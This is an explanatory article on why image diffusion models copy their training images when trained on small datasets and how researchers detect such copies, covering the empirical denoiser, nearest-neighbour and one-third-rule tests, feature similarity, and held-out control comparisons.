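# Memorisation and generalisation in image diffusion models as the training set grows

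## How does a diffusion model generate an image, and why might it copy its training set?

A diffusion model starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and uses a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time until a picture remains. Commercial generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E add a text encoder so that a written prompt steers the result. Simpler versions take no text and generate the kind of image they were trained on, such as photographs of faces.

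The network learns from a training set of n distinct images. People who build such models usually want new images, but a model can also return its training images almost unchanged. A network trained on a few hundred images mostly does this, whereas the same network trained on tens of thousands produces images that are not in its training set. The risk of copying follows directly from the quantity that training minimises.

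### Learning to remove noise

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two images x and y, written ‖x − y‖, is the straight-line distance between their points.

Noising adds an independent random draw to every number in the list. The draws come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The larger σ is, the harder it is to see the picture. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses values of σ from 0.002 to 80 for image data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. At σ = 80, the noise is about 160 times as strong as the signal, and a noised photograph is practically indistinguishable from pure noise.

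Training repeats one exercise many times. The training program picks a training image y and a noise level σ, adds noise to obtain x, and passes x to the network, which outputs an estimate of the clean image. This network is the denoiser, D. The denoising loss at noise level σ is its average squared error:

L(D; σ) = average of ‖D(x; σ) − y‖², where x = y + noise of level σ

The average is over all training images and all possible noise draws. A single network handles every noise level, and its training loss is a weighted average of L over σ. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) trains the network to predict the noise instead of the clean image. Subtracting the predicted noise recovers the clean image, so the two tasks differ only in how they weight the noise levels. The paper also shrinks the image while adding noise, which changes only the scaling of the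 formulas.

Several clean images could usually have produced the same noisy one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, call this average the conditional mean. If y is the clean image and x the noisy one, the best denoiser is D(x) = E[y | x]. At very high noise, almost any image could have produced x, so the conditional mean is close to the average of the whole dataset, which is a blur. A single pass through even a perfect denoiser therefore does not yield a sharp picture.

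### From the denoiser to the score

To generate images, a sampler needs to know in which direction to change a noisy image so that it becomes more typical of the data. Let p(x; σ) be the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x; σ): a list of numbers, as long as the image itself, that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The density of photographs is far too complicated to write down. Its score, however, comes straight out of the denoiser:

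score = (D(x) − x) / σ²

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace this equation to work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961, and many papers call it Tweedie's formula. The proof starts from the density of noisy images, which is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image y. The gradient of a single bump at x equals the bump's height there times (y − x)/σ². Adding up these gradients and dividing by the total height gives the gradient of log p, which is therefore an average of (y − x)/σ², weighted by how probable each y is given x. The average of y under those weights is the conditional mean, which the best denoiser outputs.

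So the score is the correction that the denoiser makes to the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. Errors in the denoiser's output therefore cause errors in the score.

### Generating from a noise seed

Generation runs the noising backwards. It starts from a random image at the highest noise level and follows an equation that ties every small reduction in σ to a change in x:

dx/dσ = −σ · score = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

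Researchers call this the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). With the exact score, it carries noisy images at one noise level to noisy images at a lower level with the right distribution, and at σ = 0 it delivers clean images. A computer follows it in finite steps. The simplest step, from σ down to a smaller value σ′, is

new x = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x; σ)

If the step halves the noise level, the new image is the average of the old image and the denoiser's output. The next step applies the denoiser to this cleaner image, which lets it make a more specific prediction. The broad layout settles before the detail. Karras and colleagues add a correction to each step and need 35 network evaluations to generate a 32-by-32-pixel image.

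In this procedure, the random starting image, called the noise seed, completely determines the output for a given model and set of steps. The sampler that Ho and colleagues describe instead mixes fresh noise into the image at every step but the last, so the same starting image can lead to different pictures. In theory, both kinds of sampler generate the same distribution of images.

Deterministic sampling turns a model into a function from seeds to images. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, call this function the sampling map. An experimenter can compare two models directly by giving both the same seed and the same steps, because any difference between the outputs then comes from a difference between the denoisers. With a stochastic sampler, the experimenter would also have to fix every later noise draw.

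### The exact minimiser of the loss

Suppose the denoiser reached the lowest possible loss on a training set of n images x₁, …, xₙ. Karras and colleagues derive the form of this denoiser, known as the empirical denoiser, and it does not depend on the network.

The noisy images that training produces lie in n overlapping clouds, one around each training image. At a particular noisy point x, cloud i has a density proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The contribution of the point x to the loss is therefore proportional to

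Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) · ‖D(x) − xᵢ‖²

The value of D at one point does not affect the loss at any other, so each point allows a separate minimisation. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives a weighted average:

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weights are positive and add up to one. Each wᵢ is the probability, given only the noisy image, that x came from training image i. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) describes the computation as a guessing game about which training image lies behind the noise.

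The guess becomes easy as the noise falls. Let x₁ be the training image nearest to x, and compare its weight with that of some other image xⱼ:

wⱼ / w₁ = exp(−(‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − x₁‖²) / 2σ²)

The difference in the inner brackets is positive because x₁ is nearer. As σ shrinks, dividing this difference by 2σ² makes the exponent more and more negative, so the ratio goes to zero. If Δ is the gap in squared distance between the nearest and second-nearest images, the other weights sum to at most (n − 1) · exp(−Δ/2σ²). So w₁ tends to 1 and D(x) tends to x₁.

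Once D(x) is practically equal to x₁, the equation for generation becomes dx/dσ = (x − x₁)/σ. Its solutions are straight lines along which x − x₁ shrinks in proportion to σ. As x moves towards x₁, x₁ remains the nearest image, so the weights do not shift to another one, and x equals x₁ when σ reaches zero. The seed determines which training image is reached, but every seed ends at one of them, except in rare ties where two images stay equally near. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) describes the same result in terms of distributions, explaining that the exact score of the noised training set reverses the noising and so reproduces the training set.

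In high dimensions, a larger training set hardly dilutes the weights, so it does little to prevent this. For example, suppose two images of 3,072 numbers each, on a scale from −1 to 1, typically differ by 0.5 in each number. The squared distance between them is 3,072 × 0.25 = 768. If noise of level σ = 1 is added to the first, enough to hide most of what a viewer would recognise, the exponent for the second is about −384, give or take 28, and its weight is of the order of 10⁻¹⁶⁷. Even fifty thousand such images would have a negligible share of the total weight, because n enters the bound above as a factor, while the distances enter through an exponential. Hunt and colleagues note that a model using the exact score would need a number of images exponential in the dimension to avoid memorising.

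### Two training points on a line

The smallest example has "images" of a single number each and a training set of two, −1 and +1. Both Karras and colleagues and Chen use it as an illustration. The squared distances from x are (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1 and (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. The terms x² and 1 appear in both and cancel from the weights, which leaves

w₊ = e^(x/σ²) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) and w₋ = 1 − w₊

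The denoiser's output is w₊ · (+1) + w₋ · (−1), which simplifies to

D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. As σ falls, the curve steepens towards a sudden jump at zero. The table gives results for the noisy value x = 0.5 at four noise levels.

| Noise level σ | x/σ² | Weight of +1 | D(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
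| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 5.56 | 0.99999 | 0.99997 |

At σ = 1, the value 0.5 could easily have come from either point, so the output is 0.46, a compromise that resembles neither. The score is (0.46 − 0.5)/1, or about −0.04, which is almost no pull. At σ = 0.3, noise would have had to move the point −1 by five standard deviations to reach 0.5, so the output is practically 1. The score is then (1 − 0.5)/0.09, or about 5.6, a strong pull towards +1.

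A positive noise seed therefore always ends at +1 and a negative one at −1, while a seed of exactly zero stays at zero. Even if the two training points came from a distribution that covers the whole interval between them, the exact minimiser of the loss would not generate a valid new sample such as 0.5.

### Why fitting the data exactly is different here

This may surprise readers who know machine learning from classification, where a perfect fit to the training data is often harmless. In supervised learning, a network learns to predict a given answer, such as the label "cat", from an input. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks reached zero training error even on images with completely random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. With the correct labels, the same networks can fit the training set and still label new images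 well, so the capacity to memorise does no damage by itself. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the contrast between the two cases in terms of training and test error.

A classifier that fits every training example has its outputs fixed only at those inputs, so it may interpolate sensibly between them. Denoising differs because Gaussian noise can carry a training image to any point of the space, so the loss has some weight everywhere and its minimiser is fixed everywhere. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, add that the loss cannot reach zero, since a noisy image never fully determines which training image it came from. The denoiser with the lowest possible loss is the one that copies the training images. They conclude that full memorisation and the generation of new images are incompatible in diffusion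 models, while a supervised network can fit its data exactly and still generalise.

Generalisation therefore needs its own definition for generated images. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, which means that the outputs are not copies of training images, from fidelity, which means that they are of good quality and fit the distribution from which the training images came. In these terms, generalisation requires both, because a model could achieve perfect novelty by outputting pure noise, or high fidelity by returning its training photographs. Memorisation means generating near-copies of particular training images, which a researcher can look for by measuring the outputs' distances to the training set.

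Papers use "generalisation" in different ways, which can make them appear to disagree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define it as independence from the particular training set, meaning that two models trained on different samples from the same source should learn the same denoiser. Two models could meet this definition and still both model faces inaccurately, so fidelity needs to be checked separately.

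### UNets and DiTs

In practice, the denoiser is a neural network with adjustable parameters, and most of the experiments use one of two designs. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the first, the UNet, to outline cells in microscope images. A UNet is built from convolutions, small filters that slide across the image and apply the same function to the neighbourhood of every position. Its first half shrinks the image in stages, halving the height and width each time while recording more features at each position, so that later filters cover more of the scene. The second half enlarges the result in matching stages. Links copy the features from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size, which restores fine detail lost in the shrinking. Ho and colleagues adapted this design to denoising by adding the noise level as an input and inserting attention, an operation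 that lets distant parts of the image influence one another, at a resolution of 16 by 16.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT. A DiT cuts its input into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. A stack of 12 to 28 identical blocks then processes the tokens. In each block, attention updates every token with information from all the others, and the block rescales and shifts the tokens' values according to the noise level. A last layer converts each token back into a patch of predicted noise. A DiT has to learn most spatial relations from data, whereas a UNet has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into its filters. By 2025, diffusion transformers had replaced the UNet in advanced models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers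 Efficiently via μP* (2025).

Peebles and Xie apply their DiT to compressed images instead of pixels. A separate network compresses a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. With 2 × 2 patches, the DiT processes this grid as 256 tokens. After generation, a decoder converts the grid back into pixels. The derivation of the empirical denoiser is the same, except that x₁, …, xₙ are now the compressed training images. A perfectly trained DiT would therefore return the compressed version of a training image, which the decoder would convert to pixels.

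That derivation does not depend on the architecture, so for both a UNet and a DiT, and for a hundred training images or a hundred thousand, the loss is lowest when the denoiser only copies. Trained networks do not always reach that minimum. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained UNets on photographs of faces. With up to 100 images, the networks reproduced their training faces. With 100,000, they generated convincing faces that no longer resembled any in the training set, although copying would still have given a lower loss. Limits of the network or its training must have kept them from reaching that solution. It is puzzling that a denoiser that falls short of the minimum produces good new faces, when it could just as well have produced bad ones.

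## How can distance to the nearest training image reveal a copy?

To find the training-set size at which a model stops copying, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a generated image is a copy. People can judge this by eye if they see the image beside the training image it most resembles, but experiments produce thousands of images. Most studies therefore compute the distance from each generated image to every training image and take the smallest, called the nearest-neighbour distance. If this distance is small enough, the image counts as memorised. Studies differ in how they measure distance and in how small it must be.

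### Distance in pixels

The simplest measure is the typical difference between corresponding numbers in two images a and b, each a list of D numbers between 0 and 1:

d(a, b) = √( (1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

The distance used here is the straight-line distance between two images divided by √D, which makes images of different sizes comparable. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) explains why classifying every image below a single distance threshold as a copy failed in a search through about a million generated images. The images came from 16 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One copy lay 0.07 from its original, but another generated image that was not a copy lay even closer to its nearest training image.

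Contrast accounts for much of this. Let m be the average of an image's numbers, s their standard deviation (its contrast) and ρ the correlation between the two images. The squared distance then splits into

d² = (m_a − m_b)² + s_a² + s_b² − 2ρ · s_a · s_b

Two unrelated photographs with equal averages, a contrast of 0.25 and no correlation are about 0.35 apart. Two equally unrelated pictures of an almost plain sky, with a contrast of 0.04, are only 0.057 apart. Any threshold loose enough to catch the copy at 0.07 therefore also catches the sky pictures, and tightening it to 0.06 misses the copy while still catching them.

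*Extracting Training Data* corrects for this with a modified distance, which divides the distance to the nearest training image by α times the average distance to the n nearest, usually with n = 50 and α = 0.5. With these settings, a value below 1 means the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest are on average. If the new sky's nearest neighbour is at 0.057 and its 50 nearest average 0.065, it scores 1.75. If the copy's original is at 0.07 and the other 49 images are at 0.22, the copy scores 0.65.

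Rescaling the distance helps, but not enough. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, generated 5,000 images and looked at the ten with the smallest modified distance. Most were blurry and nearly a single colour. They resembled their nearest neighbours only in that colour and reproduced no feature specific to any training image. The formula above suggests why rescaling does not remove these false matches. When both contrasts are close to zero, the distance depends almost entirely on the difference in average colour. A plain grey output can match the shade of one training image to within 0.01 while its 50 nearest neighbours differ from it by 0.05 on average. This gives a score of 0.4, which is lower than that of the real copy.

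Kriplani and colleagues then tried a fix from the earlier work. They split every image into 4 × 4 patches and used the largest patch distance instead of the distance over the whole image. Suppose two pictures of sky differ by 0.02 almost everywhere, but one has a bird in a sixteenth of its area, where they differ by 0.4. The distance is about 0.10 over the whole image but 0.4 in the patch with the bird. The patch distance therefore helps separate different pictures that share a background. It doesn't help with single-colour images, which still made up the ten closest matches.

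Pixel distance can also miss a copy. If a model reproduces a detailed photograph but shifts it by a few pixels or mirrors it, the corresponding pixels no longer match, and the distance can be as large as for an unrelated picture. Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, therefore switched off data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered versions of the training images, before they counted copies.

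### The one-third rule

The most common rule in experiments on training-set size needs only two distances. It goes back to Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (2023). Let d₁ be the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The image counts as memorised if

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

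A model's memorisation fraction is the share of its generated images that meet this condition. Gu and colleagues describe 1/3 as an empirical threshold that matches human perception of copying. They generate 10,000 images per model because resampling showed the fraction hardly varies beyond that number.

If the copy at d₁ = 0.07 has its second-nearest training image at 0.24, the ratio of the two distances is 0.29, so the image counts as memorised. The new sky, with neighbours at 0.057 and 0.060, has a ratio of 0.95 and does not count, although it is closer to a training image than the copy is. Contrast largely cancels out of the ratio. The plain grey output remains a problem because a single close match in shade can still produce a small ratio.

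Under the rule, how much an image can differ from a training image and still count as a copy depends on the other training images. With just two training images a distance s apart, the points that count as copies of one fill a ball that extends s/4 towards the other and s/2 away from it. Even a rather different picture can therefore count as a copy of an isolated training image, while in a crowded region only a very accurate reproduction does.

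This rule can become stricter as the training set grows, because added images can bring the second-nearest one closer but can never move it further away. The same imperfect copy may count as memorised against 1,000 images but not against 50,000 that include them, so part of a fall in the memorisation fraction could come from the stricter rule. Gu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the plain average of d₁, and the factors they studied affected memorisation in the same way. This agreement is reassuring because the plain average is biased in the opposite direction, as a larger training set shortens d₁ even for a model that copies nothing.

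Researchers still use the rule. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model trained on 4,096 photographs of faces. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses a cut-off of one third, and notes that the criterion does not require an exact copy.

Other studies modify this rule. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares squared distances and leaves the threshold c free, with c = 1/9 giving the original rule. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) takes the second neighbour only from the same class in its experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and deer. This can increase d₂ but never reduce it, so the rule can count more images as copies. The paper notes that memorisation "has no unique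 operational definition".

### How duplicates defeat the rule

The one-third rule relies on the training set containing no near-duplicates of the original. Suppose it contains one, such as the same photograph saved with different compression, at a distance of 0.02 from the original. If the copy's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two files, then d₂ ≈ √(0.07² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.073. The ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.96, so the image no longer counts as a copy. If the training set contains an exact duplicate, the rule misses even a perfect copy, because both distances are zero and the first is therefore not less than a third of the second.

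*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the images models memorise are typically either far from other training images or repeated in the dataset. The rule is well suited to detecting copies of the isolated images but misses copies of the repeated ones. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, so a memorisation fraction of zero on that dataset does not rule out copies of them.

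A researcher can remove near-duplicates from the training set before the search. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) does this for ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection. It deletes images that lie within a distance of 35 of another image in the compressed representation the model works on. It then counts a generated image as a copy if 1.82 · d₁ < d₂, which is a d₁/d₂ ratio below 0.55. An image with d₁ = 0.07 and d₂ = 0.15 would count as new under the original rule but as memorised under this one. Removing duplicates also requires a further threshold for how similar two training images must be before one is deleted.

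A test that uses a fixed radius around each training image needs no comparison with a second neighbour, so a duplicate in the training set does not hide a copy. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) count a generated image as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image is within a quarter of the median spacing between real images. Near-duplicates do complicate counting how many different training images a model has copied, because the zones around them overlap.

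### Distance in learned features

Pixel distances are meant to detect near-identical reproductions. Kriplani and colleagues distinguish these from reconstructive memorisation, in which a model reproduces a particular object or person from a training image but the overall picture differs. To find such cases, researchers pass the generated image and the training image through another trained network, which turns each into a vector of features. They usually compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

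The measured distance depends on which differences the network learned to ignore. SSCD (Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection) learned to give an image and its edited versions similar features, so it can recognise a copy after cropping or a change of colour. For the same reason, a high SSCD similarity does not establish that the pixels match. Inception is an image classifier whose features are used to compute FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones. Training a classifier does little to preserve differences that do not affect the label, so two different photographs of the same breed of dog may have similar features. DINOv2 learned general-purpose features without labels, and these reflect the subject and layout of a picture more than its exact pixels. Kriplani and colleagues note that its predecessor, DINO, is poor at detecting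 pixel-level copies.

These networks also work best on the kind of image they were trained on. *Extracting Training Data* reports that comparing features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, did not reliably identify copies on CIFAR-10. Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only for large collections of natural images such as ImageNet. For a specialised dataset, they suggest retraining the network and checking its results by hand. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) trains a network on brain scans so that the cosine similarity of two scans' feature lists approximates SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images.

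Pixel and feature distances can disagree almost completely. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) describes a search through 50,000 images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers took the 300 closest matches by a calibrated pixel distance and the 300 closest by SSCD feature distance. The two lists overlapped so little that together they contained just under 600 different images. People then labelled all of them by eye.

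| Measure | What it catches | What it misses or gets wrong | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance with a fixed radius | Near-identical copies, including copies of duplicates | Shifted or mirrored copies; flags flat images | Majhi and Bagchi |
| Pixel distance relative to the 50 nearest images, whole or in patches | Copies that stand out from their neighbours | Shifted copies; still flags single-colour images | Kriplani and colleagues, as a test of the measure |
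| One-third rule | Near-identical copies of isolated images | Copies of duplicates; shifted copies | Jaziri and colleagues; *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* |
| SSCD similarity | Copies with edits such as cropping | Unreliable on specialised images; does not establish a pixel match | Jaziri and colleagues, for Stable Diffusion |
| Classifier or general-purpose features (Inception, ResNet-18, DINOv2) | Images with similar content | Confuses a similar subject with a copy | Zhou and colleagues, with ResNet-18 and alongside pixels |
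| Features trained on the dataset's own domain | Copies among images that all look alike | Needs new training and new cut-offs for each domain | *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* |

### From single images to a score for the model

A study has to condense the distances or similarities of thousands of generated images into one score. Some studies report the 95th percentile of the SSCD similarities. If 3% of a model's outputs are copies, they can all lie above the 95th percentile, and removing them might barely change the score. Kriplani and colleagues recommend instead counting the images beyond each of several thresholds.

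Studies also differ in what they count. The memorisation fraction is the share of generated images that are copies, whereas the brain-scan study reports the share of training images that have at least one copy in the output. These two shares can differ for the same model. Majhi and Bagchi found that a model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies in 500 attempts (80%), but they were copies of only 128 different training images (64%).

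### Where the thresholds come from

For SSCD, a common convention is that a cosine similarity above 0.6 indicates memorisation. This threshold comes from work on varied photographs and does not transfer well to datasets whose images resemble one another. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses 0.85 for microscope pictures of embryos, which all look much alike. The researchers chose this threshold by altering real images to see what similarities resulted and by inspecting generated images beside their closest matches at various similarity levels. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) calls images above 0.9 memorised and those below 0.5 generalised, leaving the wide range in between unlabelled.

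*ScoreDial* (2026), a study of how to control visual attributes in generated pictures, shows how much typical similarity varies between datasets. For each of its four training sets, it measures the similarity of every training image to its nearest neighbour in the set. The average is 0.28 for interiors, 0.56 for soap, 0.66 for food and 0.87 for tyres. With a cut-off of 0.6, a typical food photograph would count as a copy of another one. The closest of 50 generated food images also scored 0.66, at about the 48th percentile of the similarities within the training set, so it was about as close to a training image as a typical training image is to its nearest neighbour.

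The distances between training images are the best reference a training set can provide, but they depend on how the set was assembled. The tyre set includes mirrored versions of some images, which makes its images more similar to each other and so makes a real copy look normal. If the training images were independent draws from one source, a training image's distance to the rest would be a fair guide to a new image's distance, but we cannot tell from the training set whether they were.

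The other thresholds rest on human judgement or on earlier datasets. The threshold of one third matched what people perceived as copying, and the search through 50,000 CIFAR-10 images stopped at rank 300 because later matches no longer looked memorised. Majhi and Bagchi object that nearly all such detectors produce scores without showing what distribution of scores to expect from a model that has memorised nothing. A distance of 0.07 could mean that the model copied, or that the source is so uniform that any new picture from it would be just as close to some training image. The distances to the training set are the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires images from the same source that the model was not trained on.

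## Why compare with images the model never saw?

A researcher can test whether a small distance to the training set is a sign of copying by setting some images aside before training, as a control split, and measuring how far the outputs lie from those too. The model cannot have copied an image it never saw, so if an output lies 0.07 from its nearest training image and about as far from its nearest control image, that distance is normal for this source. If thousands of outputs lie around 0.07 from the training set but 0.20 from the control split, the similarity among the source's images does not explain the difference.

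The argument depends on random assignment. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 20,000 photographs in half, trains a model on one half and keeps the other as controls. If an output does not depend on which photographs went into which half, its nearest photograph among all 20,000 is equally likely to come from either. About half of the outputs should therefore be nearer to a training image than to a control, and typical distances to the two sets should be equal. Without random assignment, the training set might hold studio portraits and the control set snapshots. A model that copied nothing would still generate studio portraits, which would be nearer to the training set.

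A real model depends on its training images, but if it learns only their broad features, its outputs are barely closer to them than to control images, which it never saw. An extreme case is a model that always outputs the average of its n training images. If V is the average squared distance of images from the true mean of the source, the squared distance from the model's output averages V(1 − 1/n) for training images and V(1 + 1/n) for control images. With 3,000 training images, these averages differ by less than 0.07%.

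### Two ways to use the held-out images

The most direct way to use this argument is to measure each generated image's distance to its nearest training image and to its nearest control image. Wang and colleagues do this for networks trained on 300 to 30,000 images, with two non-overlapping splits of equal size for each training set size.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use the held-out images differently. They measure both the generated images and the held-out images against the same training set, so this is a fixed-reference test. Let A be the distance from a random held-out image to its nearest training image, and B the distance from a random generated image to its nearest training image. The null hypothesis is

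Pr(B > A) = 1/2

A model that samples exactly from the source satisfies this, because its outputs are statistically like the held-out images. A probability well below 1/2 suggests copying. If it is well above 1/2, the outputs are further from the training images than held-out images are, which suggests the model fits the data poorly.

The Mann-Whitney U statistic estimates this probability. The researcher compares every generated distance with every held-out distance and counts the pairs in which the generated one is larger. With m generated and h held-out images there are mh pairs, and under the null hypothesis U should be near mh/2. The z-score expresses the deviation in standard deviations:

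z = (U − mh/2) / √(mh(m + h + 1)/12)

For example, suppose four held-out images have distances of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four generated images have distances of 2, 3, 6.5 and 7.5.

| Generated distance | Held-out distances it exceeds | Pairs counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0 |
| 6.5 | 5, 6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 |

So U is 5 out of 16 pairs, which gives an estimated probability of 0.31. Under the null hypothesis, the expected U is 8, with a standard deviation of √12 ≈ 3.46, so z is (5 − 8)/3.46 ≈ −0.87. Two of the generated images are much nearer to the training set than any held-out image, but four images are too few to conclude anything. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels "generated" and "held-out" to these eight distances, 17 (24%) give a U of 5 or less. Meehan and colleagues ask for more than 20 images in each group before they treat z as normally distributed.

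With 100 images in each group and the same probability of 0.31, z would be about −4.6. The score therefore depends on the number of images as well as the strength of the effect. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to generated three-dimensional objects, and compares z between models only when the numbers of generated and held-out objects are the same.

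### Larger sets have nearer neighbours

The two-set comparison is only fair if the training set and the control split are equally large, because nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a set grows. How fast they shrink depends on the effective dimension k, roughly the number of independent ways in which an image can vary and still belong to the source. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, show that the share of the source's images within a small distance r of a given image grows in proportion to r^k, provided the images fill a smooth k-dimensional surface. Among n images, the nearest one typically lies where n · r^k reaches a fixed value, so

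nearest-neighbour distance ∝ n^(−1/k)

Suppose 80% of the images go into training and 20% into the control split, and the effective dimension is 10. Even if the model has copied nothing, the expected ratio of training distance to control distance is 4^(−1/10), or about 0.87. With an effective dimension of 50, it would be 0.97. Counting how many outputs are nearer to the training set is even more misleading, because the nearest image to an output would be a training image 80% of the time without any copying, whatever the dimension.

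In *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) ran into this problem with an 80/20 split between training and held-out data. Their diffusion models generate lists of brain measurements instead of images, but the distances behave in the same way. Before searching for neighbours, they grouped people by covariates such as age and sex and drew equal numbers from the training and held-out sets within each group. For models of 20 measurements, the distance ratios then centred on 1, and the share of generated samples nearer to the training data was 49.8% for one network design and 50.0% for the other.

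Cutting the training set down to the size of the held-out set makes the comparison less sensitive to copying. It discards about three quarters of the training examples, and a copy of a discarded example no longer has its original to match. If a model produced only exact copies, spread evenly over its training set, only a quarter of them would find a perfect match. The rest would divide about equally between the two sets, so 62.5% of outputs would be nearer to the training data instead of 100%. If one output in a hundred were a copy, the share would be 50.1%. The brain study's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against widespread copying than against occasional copying.

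Meehan and colleagues saw a similar loss when they ran an older nearest-neighbour test on handwritten digits. That test needs as many generated images as training images, so they reduced the training set to 10,000. With this smaller set, the generators that copied most came closest to the ideal score. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out as many images as they train on, although this leaves fewer images for training.

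The fixed-reference test measures the distances from generated images and from held-out images to the same training set, so a few thousand held-out images can serve as the baseline for a training set of any size.

### Over-smooth images can look like copies

The fixed-reference test can also mislead, because its null hypothesis assumes a model that reproduces the source exactly, and a model can fail to do that without copying anything. Suppose a model makes its pictures slightly too smooth, with a contrast of 0.20 where real photographs have 0.25. Two unrelated photographs with equal averages are √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.354, apart, but a generated picture and an unrelated photograph with the same average are only √(0.20² + 0.25²), or 0.320, apart. The generated picture is therefore about 10% nearer to the training images than a real new photograph would be, and enough such pictures produce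 a strongly negative z. They are also about 10% nearer to the control images, so the effect cancels in a two-set comparison.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested the fixed-reference score on artificial data with a known source. They drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from five clusters in the plane, and built several "models" with known faults. One output only the cluster centres, an extreme form of over-smoothing with no copying.

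They also computed a modified score that measures how far the training points and the test points lie from their nearest generated point. Both groups are compared with the same generated set, so a lack of variety in that set affects them alike. A two-set comparison measures in the opposite direction, from the generated points to the training and test points, but it also treats the training and test data in the same way.

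| Artificial model | Fixed-reference score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the true source | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the cluster centres | −16.14 | −0.86 |
| Exact copies of training points | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 18.42 | 1.37 |

The fixed-reference score for the cluster centres is well into the range its users would read as copying. The modified score is close to zero for the cluster centres and strongly negative only for the real copies. This supports the argument that a symmetric comparison cancels the effect of over-smooth outputs, although the experiment used points in a plane rather than images.

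Results on real images fit this explanation. Stein and colleagues scored eleven models trained on ImageNet and found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying in any of them. Ten had fixed-reference scores between 34 and 124. The eleventh scored −43, and people mistook its images for real ones more often than any other model's. Meehan and colleagues had earlier obtained negative scores for BigGAN, a different type of image generator, unless they set it to produce nearly its maximum variety. They took the negative scores as a sign that its outputs were too close to the training images, but low variety could also produce negative scores.

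This problem matters for experiments on training-set size because small training sets also make images smoother. Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on 3,000 faces generate smoother skin and backgrounds, and faces closer to the average. Their two-set comparison no longer shows copying at that size, but a fixed-reference test on the same images could falsely indicate it.

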